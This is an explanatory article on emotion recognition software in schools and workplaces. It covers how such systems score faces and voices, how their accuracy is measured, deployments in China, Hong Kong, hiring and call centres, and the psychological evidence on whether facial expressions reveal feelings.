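# Emotion recognition in schools and workplaces: accuracy, population bias and legal limits

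## What do emotion recognition systems measure, and where are they used?

Emotion recognition software infers a person's emotion from the face, voice, body or physiological signals such as heart rate. It comes from affective computing, a branch of computer science that Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named in a 1995 technical report. Some schools use it to look for boredom or inattention during lessons, and some employers use it to rank job applicants or coach staff during phone calls. Vendors often sell it with engagement detection software, which rates how attentive a pupil or worker is, usually from video. The European Union has banned most emotion inference in schools and workplaces, but the United States has no equivalent national ban. Schools in China have tried several systems in ordinary lessons.

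One of those trials began in May 2018 at Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School in eastern China. The school had developed a "Smart Classroom Behaviour Management System" with Hikvision, the world's biggest producer of surveillance cameras. Cameras at the front of the room scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds. The software sorted each face into one of seven states (fear, happiness, disgust, sadness, surprise, anger or neutral) and each body into one of six behaviours, such as reading, writing or laying the head on the desk. A screen near the teacher showed each pupil's grade of A, B or C, and twenty minutes into the lesson it listed the inattentive pupils. The fullest account in English is *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a report by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19. According to the school's administrators, resting the head on the desk was the only behaviour that counted against pupils,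 and those who did it often enough to pass a preset threshold got a C. If that is right, a pupil could get the lowest grade for posture alone, whatever emotions the software had recorded.

### From a video frame to a score

To analyse a video frame of a pupil frowning at a geometry problem, the software first has to find her face and draw a box around it. If she has turned to a neighbour or covered her mouth with her hand, the system may fail to detect her face, and its figures for the class will leave her out or count her as absent.

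Next, the system converts the pixels inside the box into features it can compare across faces. Older systems place landmarks, which are points along the brows, eyelids, nose and lips, then calculate how far the distances between them have shifted from those on a neutral face (Prégent, 2026, *Emotional privacy*). Newer systems mostly use a deep neural network, which learns its own features from a large number of labelled examples. This tends to raise accuracy but makes it hard to tell which features produced a given result.

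Many systems also estimate action units, the numbered muscle movements in the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible facial movement by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. Action unit 4 is lowering the brow, 6 is raising the cheeks and 12 is pulling up the corners of the lips. Each code describes only a movement, so a trained human coder can check it against the image.

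A classifier then converts movements or features into an emotion label. In the simplest kind, a programmer writes the rules by hand, such as reporting surprise if the eyes are wide and the mouth is open. A machine-learning classifier instead learns the statistical link between features and labels from labelled examples. A pupil who is concentrating could be labelled angry, because many people lower their brows when they concentrate and a lowered brow is also part of the standard pattern for anger.

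The output usually takes one of three forms. Most systems use the basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), often with "neutral" added, and give each a percentage, such as 80% afraid, 10% surprised, 5% sad and 5% angry. These percentages usually show how the classifier divides its confidence among its categories, not how strongly the person feels each emotion. The system cannot report a state missing from its list, such as confusion. Other systems place the person on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). Engagement detectors report a level, such as low or high, and may infer it from gaze or posture without using emotion categories. The school or employer then averages the results over several minutes, sets a threshold and decides who receives an alert.

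The software measures a movement, then infers a state of mind from it. In an interview for Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett says that the technology as advertised routinely conflates the two. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far a face shows a feeling at all.

This no longer requires special equipment. *OpenFace 3.0* (2025) presents a free toolkit that uses one network to find landmarks, action units, gaze direction and emotion in real time on a standard computer. General-purpose models that accept video can skip the intermediate steps, so a user can upload a clip and ask which emotion it shows. Voice-based systems and wearable sensors follow the same general steps, but voice systems use pitch, loudness and pace instead of landmarks, and wearables use heart rate and skin conductance.

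### Where the right answers come from

Developers train and score a system by comparing its output with reference labels. Feelings are harder to label than a dog in a photograph. Labels for feelings usually come from three sources, each of which records something different.

The first is the instruction given to the person being photographed. A researcher asks an actor or volunteer to look angry, takes a picture and labels it as anger. Prégent notes that many early training sets consisted of posed, static close-ups like this and often contained no genuine emotional expressions.

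Most large datasets get their emotion labels from observers. Annotators each choose a word for a picture or clip, and the most common choice becomes the label. A system trained on these labels learns to predict which word annotators would choose for a face.

Self-report means asking people how they feel. It comes closest to what a teacher or manager presumably wants to know, but it interrupts the task and depends on people's memory and candor.

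Suppose that three of five annotators call a frowning pupil angry and two call her neutral, while she would say she was absorbed. If the majority label counts as correct, a system that outputs "anger" is marked right and one that outputs "neutral" is marked wrong, though "neutral" is nearer the truth. This can happen on a large scale. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a paper on people handing objects to and from a robot, a model described participants' emotions from video. Its descriptions had an average similarity in meaning of 0.860 to human observers' descriptions, but only 0.693 to the participants' own reports. The two figures come from separate studies, and participants gave their reports after the handover had ended, so memory may account for part of the gap. Research on speech has found a similar pattern. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) found that models trained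 on observers' labels did worse at predicting what the speakers themselves had reported. Its survey of earlier work also reports that speakers agree with observers less than observers agree with one another.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) collected customer-service messages and had both the writers and outside annotators label the emotions in them. In one recurring mismatch, writers said they were annoyed but annotators read the same messages as neutral. Polite irritation is easy to miss in text, even though a call centre might especially want to detect it.

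Observers also disagree with one another, and using the majority label hides this. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026) examined video clips on which annotators had split. The model Qwen3-VL, used without extra training, was marked wrong when it differed from the majority, but 61.69% of its eligible errors matched a label that a minority of annotators had chosen. Shuffling the errors among comparable clips lowered this to 43.13%, roughly the rate that the model's habitual confusions alone would produce. Some of the measured error therefore reflects disagreement among annotators. However, the paper cautions that matching a minority label does not establish what the person felt either.

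### How researchers score a system

Published results use a few different measures, and the same system can look good or poor depending on which one is chosen. For example, if the reference labels mark 10 of 100 pupils as confused, a system might flag 26 pupils as confused, including 8 of those 10 and 18 others.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that match the label | (8 + 72) / 100 = 80% |
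| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of confused pupils whom the system flags | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of the other pupils whom it leaves alone | 72 / 90 = 80% |
| Precision | Share of its flags that are correct | 8 / 26 = 31% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 16 / 36 = 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement with the label beyond chance | (0.80 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) = 0.35 |

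A vendor could truthfully advertise this product as 80% accurate even though more than two in three of its alarms would be false. This happens because the base rate, the share of people in whom the state is present, is low. If only 5 pupils in the room were confused, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the system would flag 4 of them along with 19 pupils who were not confused, and precision would fall to 17%. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when the state is rare. Software that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate in the original class but of no use to the teacher.

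Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The system marks 26% of pupils as "confused" and the labels mark 10%, so random answers at those rates would agree on 69% of pupils. Kappa measures how much of the remaining 31 percentage points the system achieves, and software that never flags anyone scores zero. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger groups of raters and to graded answers. *EmoNet-Face* (2025) uses it to report how well eight annotators agreed on each of 40 emotions.

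The area under the curve applies to systems that give a score rather than a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen confused pupil scores higher than a randomly chosen pupil who is not confused, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two confused pupils score 0.9 and 0.4 and three others score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the confused pupil scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the area is 0.83. The measure does not depend on the alarm threshold, so a school cannot use it to estimate how many false alarms it will get.

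When a system classifies several emotions, researchers often report its unweighted average recall, which is the simple average of its sensitivity for each emotion. This keeps a common emotion such as happiness from dominating the result. A system with sensitivities of 90% for happiness and 30% for fear scores 60%, however many happy faces the test contains. For valence and arousal scales, researchers tend to use the concordance correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement. Unlike ordinary correlation, it penalises a system whose scores rise and fall with the labels but are always too high.

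*Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (Luján-Mora, 2025) reports on a system built into Moodle, a widely used platform for online courses. The system had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%, which together give an F1 of 86%. Readers can't work out the specificity from these figures without also knowing the base rate, which is how common the target emotion was in the test. A school where that emotion is rarer should expect lower precision.

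Who was in the test matters just as much. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second yields 300 nearly identical pictures of one person. If a researcher shuffles the frames and puts some in the training data and the rest in the test data, the system can score well by recognising the person, the lighting or the chair. A person-independent test prevents this by using different people in the training and test data. A cross-dataset test goes further and uses data collected separately, from other people, with other equipment or in another setting. This is usually the closest a laboratory gets to the conditions in a school that buys a finished product. Without a description of the test, an accuracy figure is of little use in predicting how well the product will work there.

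### Schools and universities

4 Little Trees, a learning platform used in Hong Kong and made by the start-up Find Solution AI, is one of the better-known commercial examples. It tracks points on pupils' faces through the computer's camera while they do tests and homework, and identifies emotions including happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and fear. It also records marks and the time taken over each question, forecasts grades, and reports to the teacher on each pupil's motivation. CNN (2021) interviewed a vice principal who was using it in online lessons, and reported that the number of schools using it had grown from 34 to 83 over the previous year. The evidence of benefit came from the founder, Viola Lam, who said that the emotion recognition was 85% accurate in Hong Kong and that pupils who learned with the platform did 10% better in exams. CNN's article doesn't describe the labels used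 to measure accuracy or a comparison group for the exam results. The platform also sets exercises to fill gaps in a pupil's knowledge, so better exam results would not show that the emotion recognition had helped.

The main survey of mainland China is still ARTICLE 19's, which covered 27 companies, 11 of them offering emotion recognition for education. The organisation wants the technology banned. It relied largely on company websites, news coverage and Chinese academic papers, so its evidence is stronger on what firms were selling than on what classrooms used day to day. Some of the cases are still fairly well supported. Hanwang Education had supplied its Class Care System to at least seven schools by December 2017. The system's cameras photograph the whole class once a second, and it classifies pupils' behaviour as listening, writing or sleeping, for example, and issues weekly scores that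 parents can read on their phones. The firm's general manager showed an interviewer a teacher's live account at a school in Inner Mongolia. One pupil was recorded as 94% focused in English lessons but had answered only one of the teacher's questions that week, and the app rated the pupil's participation as low.

The other entries are less informative. New Oriental, a tutoring company, had put its "AI Dual Teacher Classroom" into more than 600 classrooms in 30 cities and said the product could detect emotional states. That figure counts installations, not classrooms where someone used the emotion readings. Lenovo sold educational technology to schools in at least a dozen provinces. Emotion recognition was a separable module, and ARTICLE 19 could not establish how many schools had it. Accounts conflict even for Hangzhou No. 11, the best-documented case. According to one, the system was halted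 in the month it launched. But in spring 2019 the vice principal announced that it no longer assessed facial expressions, though the cameras continued to detect heads on desks and issue behavioural scores.

A more recent Chinese dispute was about posture from the start. Nanjing University reportedly installed a 31-million-yuan "smart classroom" system covering 113 rooms in the summer of 2026. China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) reproduces a screenshot that spread online, showing a lecture with 95 of 159 expected students present and a "heads-up rate" of 92.63%, or 88 of the 95. Counting raised heads is a simple form of engagement detection, and the blogger Ye Kefei objected that a student with her head down may be concentrating on the textbook while another looks up and daydreams. Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026) reports that the university replied on 4 November, saying that the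 system no longer counted raised heads and did not collect facial data in teaching without authorisation. Caixin also found that several other universities had brought in systems that log such rates.

Facial recognition identifies people, and a school can use it for attendance or lunch payments without inferring any emotion. Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, a map published in November 2026, covers such uses as well as attempts to gauge pupils' "engagement", so a marker on it does not necessarily indicate emotion recognition.

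### Hiring and work

In recruitment, the usual setting is the recorded video interview. Airtame, a company of about 100 people that makes screen-sharing devices, hired the Munich firm Retorio to help sift its applicants. Candidates recorded 60-second answers to two or three questions. Software analysed their faces, voices and words, estimated five personality traits, and gave recruiters a ranked list. These are estimates of personality rather than emotion, but they use the same inputs and also infer inner qualities from outward expression. Airtame's head of people at the time told Scientific American that the profiling worked, and produced a chart in which the job performance of several recent sales hires tracked their scores. That is a very small sample, and the chart could not show how lower-ranked applicants would have performed. HireVue, a larger interview company that has stopped analysing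 faces, still analysed vocal tone and the text of answers when Scientific American described it. For other products, the public evidence is limited to marketing claims. The Irish Times (2026), for example, mentions that Imentiv AI, a Californian start-up, offers to read candidates' emotions from face and voice.

Call centres have used voice analysis for years. The insurer MetLife runs software that analyses agents' voices for energy, pace and tone, and Tech Brew reports that it shows a coffee cup on the screen when a worker sounds tired. *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes systems that grade calls and tell workers during calls to sound happier or more empathetic. The labour federation sponsoring the bill said that MetLife and the health insurer Humana used a product from Verint, formerly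 Cogito, and that supervisors got a report on which workers had received the most suggestions. The federation has a stake in the bill, but its account of MetLife fits the press reports. The committee called it an open question whether such tools work as advertised. It cited, as an example of the advertising, Affectiva, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that promises customers a "complete and nuanced understanding" of people's behaviour and thoughts.

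Vendors also sell software for meetings and office chat. MorphCast analyses faces on video calls and has a Zoom extension, and Aware checks Slack messages for "sentiment and toxicity". The availability of these tools does not show how many employers use them.

Patents are even weaker evidence, because most never become products. The Irish Times lists a Microsoft filing on recording body language and expressions in meetings, Amazon and Nvidia filings on inferring emotion from sound, and a Meta patent for a wearable device that would analyse its wearer's emotions from voice and surroundings. Patents do show what designers have in mind, which is why Boyd and Andalibi (2023) used them as material in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*. They concluded that the technology's failures can be invisible and may still sway important decisions about workers. Some ideas get no further than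 a prototype. An executive at the office-rental company WeWork once proposed cameras that would track moods around its buildings. The company had a working version, which gave a high score even to an uncomfortable smile, but never put it into use.

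## Does a face show what a person feels?

Most emotion recognition software depends on the idea from psychology that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, which people everywhere make and understand. Charles Darwin described such expressions in 1872. The best-known evidence came about a century later from Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who also catalogued the action units. Psychologists still disagree about this idea, but now less about the data than about how strong the link between a face and a feeling has to be before anyone can rely on it.

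### The photographs from New Guinea

Ekman and Friesen wanted to test people who had seen few Western faces, because anyone familiar with American films might have learned the expressions from them. For a study published in 1971, they tested 189 adults and 130 children from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. Each person heard a short story about an emotional event, looked at two or three photographs of posed faces, and picked the face that fitted the story. The Fore usually picked the face Ekman and Friesen expected.

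Ekman also tested whether Americans could recognise emotions in Fore faces. He read stories to Fore participants, asked them to show how their own faces would look, and filmed them. Thirty-four American students then watched nine of the participants and chose among six emotion words. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a critical review of the field, reports that the students chose the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger, 46% for disgust, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Guessing would score about 17%. A 2026 review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, credits the students with high accuracy, which is fair for happiness and sadness but not for fear.

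Many other researchers repeated the photograph test. A 2002 meta-analysis pooled 87 experiments with more than 22,000 people from over 20 cultures. When the viewer and the person in the photograph came from the same culture, viewers chose the expected emotion between 72% and 93% of the time, depending on the emotion. When they came from different cultures, the range was 58% to 88%. Researchers generally accept these figures but disagree about how to interpret them.

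In 83 of the 87 experiments, participants had to choose from a short list of answers. This method, known as forced choice, makes the theory hard to disprove. Someone looking at a scowl can't answer "puzzled" if the list doesn't include it. Happiness is usually the only pleasant emotion on offer, so a participant can match a smile to a happy story just by telling pleasant from unpleasant. Participants also rule out words they have already used. Researchers have even used this method to get participants to agree on which invented expressions match invented emotions.

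Agreement drops when people can answer in their own words. In a 2018 study by Srinivasan and Martinez, speakers of several languages gave the expected emotion word, or a synonym, between 25% and 49% of the time. Random answers would match far less often, so forced choice seems to have exaggerated a real tendency rather than created it, at least in the countries sampled.

Almost all the photographs in the experiments showed people posing, so there was usually no feeling for viewers to get right or wrong. The viewers' agreement shows that many people share an idea of what an angry face looks like, but not how often angry people look like that.

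### Four tests for reading a face

Barrett and colleagues argue that a scowl has to pass four tests before anyone can use it to infer anger.

| Test | What it requires | State of the evidence in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Angry people usually scowl | Weak for spontaneous faces |
| Specificity | People rarely scowl when they are not angry | Most studies did not report it |
| Generalisability | Both results hold in other studies, settings and populations | No measurements of spontaneous faces in remote societies |
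| Validity | The person really is angry, by some measure that does not rest on anyone's opinion | Hardly ever tested |

They count reliability and specificity rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They took these thresholds from earlier papers, including work by Ekman and by Dacher Keltner, a Berkeley psychologist who defends a version of Ekman's theory, so the thresholds did not originate with the theory's critics.

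Reliability is sensitivity under another name. It starts from the emotion and asks how often the face follows, or p(scowl | anger). A camera has only the face, and has to work back to the emotion, or p(anger | scowl). The two are connected by Bayes' rule:

p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) / p(scowl)

The share of a person's scowls that come from anger depends on how often she scowls for other reasons. Suppose a camera samples a pupil's face 1,000 times over a week of lessons. She is angry in 20 of those moments and scowls in 35% of them, which gives 7 scowls. She is concentrating in another 400 and scowls in 10% of them, which gives 40 more scowls. If she never scowls otherwise, the camera records 47 scowls, of which 7, or 15%, come from anger. Even if she scowled every time she was angry, only 20 of 60 scowls would come from anger, and software that labelled every scowl as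 anger would still be wrong two times in three.

In this example, the scowl raises the probability of anger from 2% to 15%. A psychologist testing whether scowls predict anger better than chance would report a clear effect, but a teacher who treated every scowl as a sign of anger would be wrong about six times in seven.

Validity is harder to test, because checking whether a scowl accompanies anger requires knowing when the person is angry, and no measurement of the body or brain can establish that. Skin conductance, for instance, can rise, fall or stay the same during anger. Most studies therefore rely on what participants report, or on what the researcher assumes a film clip will make them feel. If these measures of feeling are poor, the true link between feeling and face could be stronger than it appears in these studies.

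### How often the predicted face appears

Psychologists have tried to measure reliability directly by provoking an emotion and recording what the face does. Barrett and colleagues relied on an early version of a meta-analysis of 76 studies and 4,487 people by two Spanish psychologists. The predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in 11% to 35% for individual emotions, so angry people scowled about a third of the time at most.

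The published version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), reports an average effect size of .13 for emotion and expression occurring together, counting only complete expressions coded with the Facial Action Coding System. Including partial expressions and other coding methods raised it to .23. If these two figures are proportions, as in the early version, the complete expression appeared in about one episode in eight. How strongly people said they felt an emotion correlated at .30 with how strongly their faces showed it. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and results varied a good deal between samples.

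Some psychologists regard the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips, as the mark of real happiness. Crivelli and colleagues filmed judo fighters who had just won their matches. In one study, only 8 of 55 winners produced a Duchenne smile, all of them while interacting with someone. In another, 25 of 119 did. Engaging with the audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

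Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), who defend the theory, accept the meta-analysis's numbers but reject the conclusion that emotions do not reliably produce their predicted facial expressions. In *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, they estimate that the association is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses from social and personality psychology.

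They are right about that, and it matters for the theory, because a trace that appears across dozens of studies is evidence that emotion affects the face. But most effects in social psychology are small, and nobody uses them to decide what one person is feeling. A link can be strong by that field's standards and still be too weak to reliably judge what the pupil in the example above is feeling. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a 2025 paper that cites both sides of the exchange, similarly concludes that certain faces accompany certain emotions more often than chance predicts, but that the relationship is weak and variable.

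*Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions in competitive tennis* (2024) compared players with themselves from point to point and found a closer link. The intensity of positive feelings and the intensity of positive expressions had a correlation of .58 after won points. For negative feelings and expressions after lost points, it was .64. Players rated their own expressions, but independent coders also supplied evidence of the link. After won points, each extra unit of felt intensity nearly doubled the odds that two coders would both see an expression. The correlations are about twice the average from the meta-analysis, which suggests that the link depends heavily on the situation. Tennis players in a match have strong feelings and little reason to hide them. The study also distinguished only positive from negative feelings.

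A much larger experiment used people's own reports rather than observers' labels. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) recorded 45,231 facial reactions from people in North America, Europe and Japan. A neural network given only the faces could predict at least 12 dimensions of what participants said they felt, more than the six basic emotions would allow. The differences between individuals were still very large.

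Evidence from people born blind also gives slight support to the view that faces show emotion. Their spontaneous facial movements during emotion resemble those of sighted people, so people don't need to have seen a smile to produce one. But blind people make the predicted expressions no more reliably than sighted people do, and they are worse at posing them on request.

That last difference suggests that the theory seems obvious because people who can see have learned what emotions are supposed to look like. When researchers ask them to pose, they produce the standard faces more often than they do in real emotional episodes. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* (2019), participants could reproduce all the standard faces when they copied photographs, but when they worked from a described situation, only the happy and surprised faces came out clearly as intended.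 Professional actors also depart from the standard faces. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined actors' responses to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions and found moderate reliability and specificity for only three: fear, happiness and surprise. A system trained on posed pictures therefore learns expressions that people mostly don't make in real emotional episodes.

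### Later fieldwork

Until 2008, the claim that people in remote societies read faces the same way as people elsewhere rested mainly on three papers covering four samples. Accounts of how the answers were collected conflict. E. Richard Sorenson, who did fieldwork with Ekman and Friesen, later described letting people answer in their own words. Ekman had reported that people in what appear to be the same samples had to choose from a fixed set of answers, and he denied using free answers. Sorenson also wrote that when someone responded with a remark such as "she is just looking", the researchers asked for an emotion word instead.

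Two teams then returned to the question with other methods. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (2023) recounts that psychologists were failing to replicate a number of famous findings during this period. Maria Gendron and colleagues asked 65 Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of posed faces into groups instead of choosing from a list of emotion words. The groups did not match the six expected categories. Himba participants also tended to describe what a face was doing, such as looking, rather than what the person felt.

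Carlos Crivelli and colleagues showed adolescents in the Trobriand Islands, also in Papua New Guinea, photographs that Ekman had taken of Fore people in daily life. Ekman had assigned an emotion to each picture based on his knowledge of the situation. Thirty-two adolescents described the faces in their own words and 24 chose from nine words. Neither group matched Ekman's answers more often than chance, though participants often agreed with one another. In related studies, Trobrianders consistently interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face that supposedly expresses fear as a sign that the person was about to attack. A security camera built on the standard categories would presumably label that person as afraid.

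Gendron's team later repeated the exercise with the Hadza of Tanzania, who hunt and gather on the savannah where, on one account, the expressions evolved. When 43 Hadza described the faces in their own words, 65% of responses to the scowl were "anger" and 44% of responses to the smile were "happiness", both above chance. But they also used "anger" for frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces. Another 54 chose a photograph to fit a story, and did better than chance only when they could get the answer by telling pleasant from unpleasant. Those who had some schooling or spoke Swahili came closer to the expected answers. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) concludes that people use emotional knowledge from their own culture to make sense of faces.

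These samples are small, and not every recent result is negative. A 2008 study of 39 Dioula people in Burkina Faso found above-chance agreement, ranging from weak for anger and fear to strong for happiness, although it did not report specificity. All this fieldwork also tested how people read faces, not which faces they make. In 2019 Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured the spontaneous facial expressions of people in remote societies during real emotions. The fieldwork is therefore strong evidence against the idea that everyone reads these faces alike, but weaker evidence against the idea that everyone makes them.

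Rachael Jack and colleagues looked for differences between large industrial societies using a method called reverse correlation. They show a participant thousands of random combinations of facial movements on a computer-generated head. The participant gives each an emotion label, and the researchers work out statistically which movements that person associates with disgust, for example. In 2012 they found that East Asian participants, unlike Western ones, represented the intensity of an emotion through distinctive movements of the eyes. *Facial Expressions and Self-Reported Emotions When Viewing Nature Images* cites this finding as evidence against universality. In 2016 Jack's team used 30 English and 52 Chinese emotion words with participants in Britain and China, and obtained 62 separate facial patterns. But all 62 could be reduced to four broad types that both cultures shared, and two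 of these looked much like the standard happy and surprised faces.

Facial expressions are broadly similar across cultures but vary a lot in detail, which affects how well people recognise the standard ones. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a 2026 review about designing virtual characters, reports that people in East Asian cultures are often significantly less accurate than Westerners at recognising fear, surprise, anger and disgust. A broad smile may suggest competence in a Western country but naivety in an Eastern one.

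### Six million videos

The most ambitious study supporting universality is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020). Cowen and Keltner worked with a team at Google and used six million public videos from 144 countries instead of posed photographs.

For *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021), annotators watched video clips and marked which of 28 expressions they saw. They had no training or definitions, because the team wanted an average person's reading of each face. The researchers trained a neural network on these labels and kept the 16 expressions on which it performed best. Other software identified what each video was about, such as a wedding or a sporting event. The researchers then calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each context in 12 regions of the world. Expressions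 that people associate with awe appeared more often in videos of fireworks, those for amusement in videos of practical jokes, and those for triumph in videos of sport.

The regions shared about 70% of these associations, and neighbouring regions tended to be more alike than distant ones. All 16 expressions had distinct associations that held around the world.

The software identifying the context could see the video, so it might have been relying on the faces. The team therefore analysed 3 million other videos, taking the context only from titles and descriptions, and the results held.

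Lisa Feldman Barrett objects to the labels. She told Scientific American, in *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, that the annotators all came from one culture and region and could choose only emotion words such as "anger", not descriptions such as "scowl". A network trained on their labels learns their beliefs about faces and applies them to the whole world. Cowen and Prasad reply that the network performed consistently across demographic groups on a separate set of faces, but that set had similar labels, so the result can't fully answer her objection.

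Her objection casts more doubt on the names of the expressions than on the pattern. The network applied the same standard for "awe" in Brazil and India, whatever it was detecting, and biased annotators could not easily have made its results match the titles of millions of unrelated videos. The study is good evidence that people in different countries move their faces in somewhat similar ways in similar situations. It does not establish whether those movements express awe, since nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt.

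The 70% figure measures how similar the associations are from one region to another, not how strong they are. If wedding guests everywhere smiled only slightly more than other people, the results would be almost identical across regions, yet a smile would be a poor clue that someone was at a wedding. With six million videos, researchers can detect tendencies that slight.

*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) addresses part of the labelling problem by covering six countries and four languages. It identified 28 dimensions of facial expression. Expressions for 12 concepts, including anger, fear, joy and concentration, had matching meanings in all six countries. Five others, including confusion and interest, followed the same pattern but were not statistically significant in Ethiopia. This is stronger evidence for shared meanings than the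 early forced-choice studies provided, though it still concerns what viewers think a face expresses.

### One person at one moment

Researchers in Ekman's camp and their critics disagree less on this question than their public arguments suggest. Keltner and a colleague wrote in 2017 that no single set of facial movements matches every experience of an emotion, and Scientific American reports that researchers in Ekman's camp accept considerable variation. They attribute much of it to display rules, the social norms about which feelings to show, and to people's efforts to control their faces. Critics think the variation is part of the emotion itself, so an angry person may scowl in one situation and smile in another.

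It hardly matters to an employer whether Ekman or Barrett is right. Suppose a hotel receptionist smiles at a rude guest who has made her angry. Ekman would say she is masking the expression of anger, and Barrett would say she is angry in a way that suits her job. In either case, the software labels her as happy because she is smiling.

Even when the emotion is known, a person's expression is an uncertain guide to how strongly they feel it. Suppose people feel the same emotion at two moments with different strength, and that felt and visible intensity both follow a bell curve. With the meta-analysis's correlation of .30, the moment with the stronger expression will also have the stronger feeling about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The higher of the two tennis correlations, .64, raises this to 72%. Classroom software has the harder task of identifying which emotion is present,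 if any.

Knowing the situation makes a face easier to read. *Context Reconsidered* reproduces a close-up of a woman's face that is easy to misread until the full photograph shows Serena Williams just after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open. Barrett and colleagues think software might do better if it combined many signals with information about the setting and learned each person's patterns separately. The tennis results, which compared players with themselves, make that plausible. But to learn one pupil's or worker's patterns, a system would need records of what that person was feeling on many occasions, and the only practical way to get them is to keep asking the person.

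## Why do the basic emotions fit learning so badly?

Ekman and Friesen did not choose the six basic emotions with schoolwork in mind. Pupils working through a maths problem are mostly concentrating, and are seldom afraid or disgusted. The six do not include concentration or other states a teacher would want to know about, such as confusion and boredom.

*A Selective Meta-Analysis on the Relative Incidence of Discrete Affective States* (D'Mello, 2013) combined 24 studies of 1,740 people learning with tutoring software, educational games or other programs. The participants were in five countries and ranged from middle school pupils to adults. Learners or observers recorded which of 14 states occurred, and D'Mello compared each state's frequency with that of the other states in the same study. Effect sizes are positive for relatively common states and negative for relatively rare ones.

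| State | Effect size | Pattern across studies |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement or flow | 2.5 | Consistently common |
| Boredom | 0.19 | Varied widely |
| Confusion | 0.12 | Varied widely |
| Curiosity | −0.10 | Varied widely |
| Happiness | −0.13 | Varied widely |
| Frustration | −2.5 | Varied widely |
| Anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise, anxiety, contempt, delight | −6.5 to −0.78 | Consistently rare |

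Five of the six basic emotions are in the bottom row. The figure for frustration may be a misprint for −0.25, because *Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014) summarises the same results as showing that confusion was only somewhat more frequent than frustration. The studies also covered ordinary study sessions at a computer, and anxiety is presumably more common in an exam hall.

*Better to Be Frustrated than Bored* (Baker, D'Mello and colleagues, 2011) reports the share of time learners spent in each state, which effect sizes don't show. It covers three groups: 28 American undergraduates using AutoTutor, a computer tutor that holds typed conversations; 36 Filipino high school pupils playing a puzzle game called The Incredible Machine; and 140 Filipino pupils using Aplusix, an algebra program. On average, learners spent 60% of the time in engaged concentration and 13% confused. Boredom, frustration,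 delight and a neutral state took up 4% to 6% each, and surprise 1%. The large algebra group has the most influence on these averages. The AutoTutor students reported boredom, confusion and frustration about as often as concentration.

Raters in these three studies could not choose anger, fear, disgust or sadness, so the meta-analysis is better evidence that those emotions are rare. But the percentages show that a six-emotion system could report little correctly. For most of the lesson, its best answer would be "neutral", which also covers a pupil who has stopped paying attention.

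### Why confusion can help

Suppose a pupil is working steadily on a geometry proof and reaches a step that contradicts something she thought she knew. *Dynamics of affective states during complex learning* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2012) proposes a model in which this impasse confuses her. If she resolves it, she becomes engaged again. If she can't, she becomes frustrated, and if the frustration lasts, she gets bored and gives up.

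In their later chapter, D'Mello and Graesser suggest there is a zone of optimal confusion. The contradiction has to be big enough for the pupil to notice but not so big that it bewilders her. The confusion has to last long enough for her to start looking for its source but not so long that she becomes frustrated. They had not measured these limits and expected them to vary with the pupil and the task.

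The evidence that confusion can help comes mostly from laboratories. In a 2004 study, observers recorded the states of 34 people every five minutes as they used AutoTutor, and confusion was the only state that predicted how much they learned. Later experiments tried to cause confusion by having learners discuss flawed research studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, who sometimes contradicted each other. The software corrected all the false statements before the end. Learners who were confused by the contradictions learned substantially more from those discussions than from ones without contradictions, while those who were not confused learned about the same from both.

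The researchers decided which learners heard a contradiction but not which ones became confused, and those who noticed the problem may simply have been paying closer attention. D'Mello and Graesser attribute the learning to the thinking that confusion prompts, not to the feeling. In another of their experiments, people diagnosing a broken device did better on a later test if they had partly resolved their confusion than if they had stayed confused.

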